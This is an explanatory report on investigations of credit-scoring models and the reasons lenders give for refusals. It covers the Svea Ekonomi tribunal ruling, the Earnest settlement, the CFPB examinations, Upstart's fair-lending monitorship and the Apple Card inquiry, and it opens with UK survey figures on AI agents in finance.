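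The Bank of England published a newer edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or expected to within the next year.

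This 2% is the share of firms with highly autonomous agents. The 2024 figure was also 2%, but it measured something else. A conventional scoring model that refuses applicants automatically may not count as an agent. The regulators also caution against comparing the editions directly, because the respondents and the scope changed.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The answers are self-assessments and cover every kind of AI in finance, not only credit models. But a lender that relies on a supplier's account of how its credit model works also depends on that supplier for the accuracy of the reasons it gives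 applicants.

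## What investigations of particular lenders found

People who complain about a lender's algorithm may mean that the model is biased, that the stated reasons are false, or that nobody gave them a proper explanation. A lender can have one of these problems without the others. If a model penalises graduates of certain colleges and the lender admits this in its notice, the reason is accurate but the model may still be biased. If a fair model refuses someone because of their debts but the lender's notice gives the length of their employment as the reason, only the reason is wrong. A lender may also know why it refused someone but fail to tell them.

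### Models that put a group at a disadvantage

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it didn't have to justify its decision, and then that it had relied on a statistical credit rating. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the country's equality tribunal.

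The man had no payment defaults on file, and Svea had not asked about his income. His score depended on where he lived, his gender, his age and his first language. The scoring system gave fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea would have approved him if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

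*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) analyses the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal accepted that lenders may assess creditworthiness, but held that they must look at the individual's own credit history, income and assets, and may not base a decision solely on how other people behave. All credit scores draw on other people's behaviour, because developers use data on past borrowers to set the weights, so which scores are allowed depends on how "solely" is interpreted. A scorecard that counts an applicant's own late payments would probably be acceptable under this reasoning.

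In March 2018 the tribunal banned the practice as discrimination on several grounds at once. It threatened Svea with a €100,000 fine unless the company changed its policy within six months, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021). Svea objected that no outside body should set a lender's credit criteria, but it did not appeal. The method was simple enough for anyone to follow, so complexity did not cause the discrimination. An honest explanation of what would have changed the result would have exposed the discrimination immediately.

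The model in a later US case was also readable. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans started as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. The attorney general's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), nevertheless refers to artificial intelligence models.

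Until September 2017, that scorecard used the average default rate on loans to students at the applicant's college. Two graduates with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor green-card holders. The company denied the allegations but agreed to stop using the college default rate and the green-card rule.

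In *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), examiners from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that some credit card lenders' underwriting and pricing had disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners used open-source software to search for alternative models that kept the lenders' machine-learning algorithms and credit strategies. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that seemed able to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well.

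This suggests that at least part of the disparity was avoidable. But the examiners did not name the lenders or publish the size of the disparities, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the alternatives would have made. They told the lenders to search for less discriminatory models, and the lenders had begun to set up ways to do so. In July 2026, Regulation B stopped treating unequal effects alone as discrimination, so federal examiners would have a much weaker basis for giving that instruction now.

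### The dispute over Upstart's model

The best-documented search for a fairer model took place at Upstart. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm would look for less discriminatory alternatives that maintained the model's predictiveness.

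Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports. Relman Colfax had access to the model and its data, and found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Its method could not rule out that combinations of inputs did so inside the model. It also found that Upstart approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants.

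This finding alone does not show that Upstart broke the law, because Relman Colfax compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. Upstart later adopted the firm's test, which requires a search for alternatives when a group's approval rate is less than 0.9 times the comparison group's. If Upstart approved 50% of white applicants, a rate below 45% for Black applicants would trigger a search. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide challenge resulting from decades of racial inequities.

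Relman Colfax identified an alternative model that would have reduced the gap, but Upstart had updated its own model before the firm finished the analysis. Relman Colfax and Upstart then disagreed about how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. In a hypothetical example, the existing model has an accuracy of 0.700, with a likely range of 0.690 to 0.710. Relman Colfax would consider an alternative with an accuracy of 0.695 good enough because it is within that range. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly. It might find that the alternative is worse by 0.003 to 0.007, and reject it.

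Upstart's comparison is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. But as the monitor argued, a real difference can be too small to matter to the business. The monitor's range is not an ideal measure of that either, because it may mainly reflect the number of loans in the test. If so, a larger test would narrow the range, and the same loss of accuracy might become unacceptable although the business had not changed. A more practical standard, which Relman Colfax says some lenders use, is to accept any loss of accuracy too small to make them rebuild a model in normal use.

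Upstart argued that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy. The monitor found that the alternative predicted default almost as well as the existing model, but the existing model also predicts early repayment, which affects what investors earn. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Before the testing began, it had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment so that minority-serving colleges as a group were not at a disadvantage.

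### Reasons that did not match the decision

A drop-down menu allegedly led Earnest to give false reasons for declining applications. When employees declined an application manually, they had to choose up to three reasons from a fixed list. At various times the list left out inputs that the models used, such as the college default rate, the college's rank and the type of degree. When the actual reason was missing, employees picked another one.

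Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out, without any insight into the model, why it had refused the applicant. A better explanation tool might have solved this second problem, but it would not have added the missing reasons to the menu.

If the allegations are true, the false reasons also helped to hide the biased input. Applicants who weren't told that their college's default rate had counted against them had no cause to ask whether using it was fair to Black graduates.

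The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models and for checking the accuracy of every reason on its notices. The second requirement matters more here because even a lender with a fully interpretable scorecard can state the wrong reason on a notice.

The CFPB's examiners found that some car lenders had not checked whether their methods for choosing the reasons on notices gave accurate results. Some of these lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs. The examiners did not report that any particular reason was false. They told the lenders to test their methods, and in January 2025 they were still reviewing the lenders' reports on this work.

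Neither case is a clear example of a lender giving false reasons for a sound model's decisions. The attorney general also accused Earnest of using a biased model, and the examiners criticised the car lenders for keeping inputs that might stand in for race or other protected traits without looking for alternatives.

### Reasons that never reached the customer

The Apple Card became a symbol of algorithmic bias in November 2019. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He also said that customer service could not explain the algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

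For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

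This result can't be compared directly with the one at Upstart, because the New York regulators compared people with similar credit records, whereas Upstart's monitor compared whole groups. A lender could pass the first test and fail the second if one group had weaker credit records on average. The regulators warned that credit records can reflect past discrimination even when a lender uses them lawfully. They also published no detailed regression results, so outsiders can't check their conclusion.

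The bank was able to give the department the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained, such as income, debts or missed payments. The department found these decisions consistent with the bank's policy. The customers had not received these explanations, partly because the law, as the department points out, requires lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit they grant. The bank had also made new customers wait six months before they could appeal their terms, a rule it dropped after the complaints.

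In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying off overdue balances, and promises approval to those who complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been successful. The department expected nearly a third of the applicants to qualify in the following weeks. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how many people would have improved their credit without the programme. Unlike ordinary advice, the promise of approval protects applicants if the lender changes its model before they complete the steps.

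In a separate case from the tribunal's, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of an automated refusal to someone who had complained. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) says the company's general notices were too vague for applicants to understand why it made a decision. The ombudsman also rejected Svea's fixed upper age limit, because age alone does not show whether someone can pay.

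In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the company's software had refused applicants with good credit scores, and the company did not answer properly when they asked why. It is unclear from the tracker's summary whether the company knew the reasons and withheld them or could not work them out.

Earlier that month, Austria's authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically. The privacy group behind the complaint, noyb, reports that the authority ordered the agency to explain the score and banned it from running automated credit checks with the customer's data. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*, the ban applies unless the customer consents. The decision applied the CJEU's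 SCHUFA ruling to a company that does not lend.

### Which problems come to light

Most investigators looked for only some of these failures. An empty result in the table below therefore doesn't clear the lender.

| Case | Biased model | Inaccurate reasons | Poor communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi | Found | Not reported | Found |
| Earnest | Alleged and denied | Alleged and denied | Not reported |
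| Card lenders examined by the CFPB | Disparities found | Not reported | Not reported |
| Car lenders examined by the CFPB | Possible proxies not reviewed | Accuracy not validated | Not reported |
| Upstart | Disparities found, no violation established | Not tested | Not tested |
| Apple Card | No evidence found | None found among complainants | Found |

False reasons are probably the hardest of these problems to discover through complaints. The Apple Card customers complained because the results surprised them, and almost all had obtained credit easily before. Someone who receives a false but plausible reason may never suspect that it is false. Finding the weaknesses at Earnest and the car lenders took investigators with access to internal records.

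The number of cases also depends on what authorities choose to pursue. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Finance, Insurance and Consulting* (2026) counted 307 fines in that sector by May 2026. Spain had imposed 120 of them and Hungary 15, a difference that may reflect the regulators as much as the companies. In the United States, Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as part of a wave of state enforcement after the federal government cut back its own. A fall in federal cases would therefore not show that lenders had improved.

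Finland's well-known tribunal ruling against Svea concerned one lender, but the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said at the time that others used similar scoring, according to Equinet. Eight years later, the country's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), reviewed lenders' practices and found that some had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. In a separate assessment, FIN-FSA found that some lenders used gender or native language to judge credit risk, two of the factors that had led Svea to refuse the man a loan for building materials.
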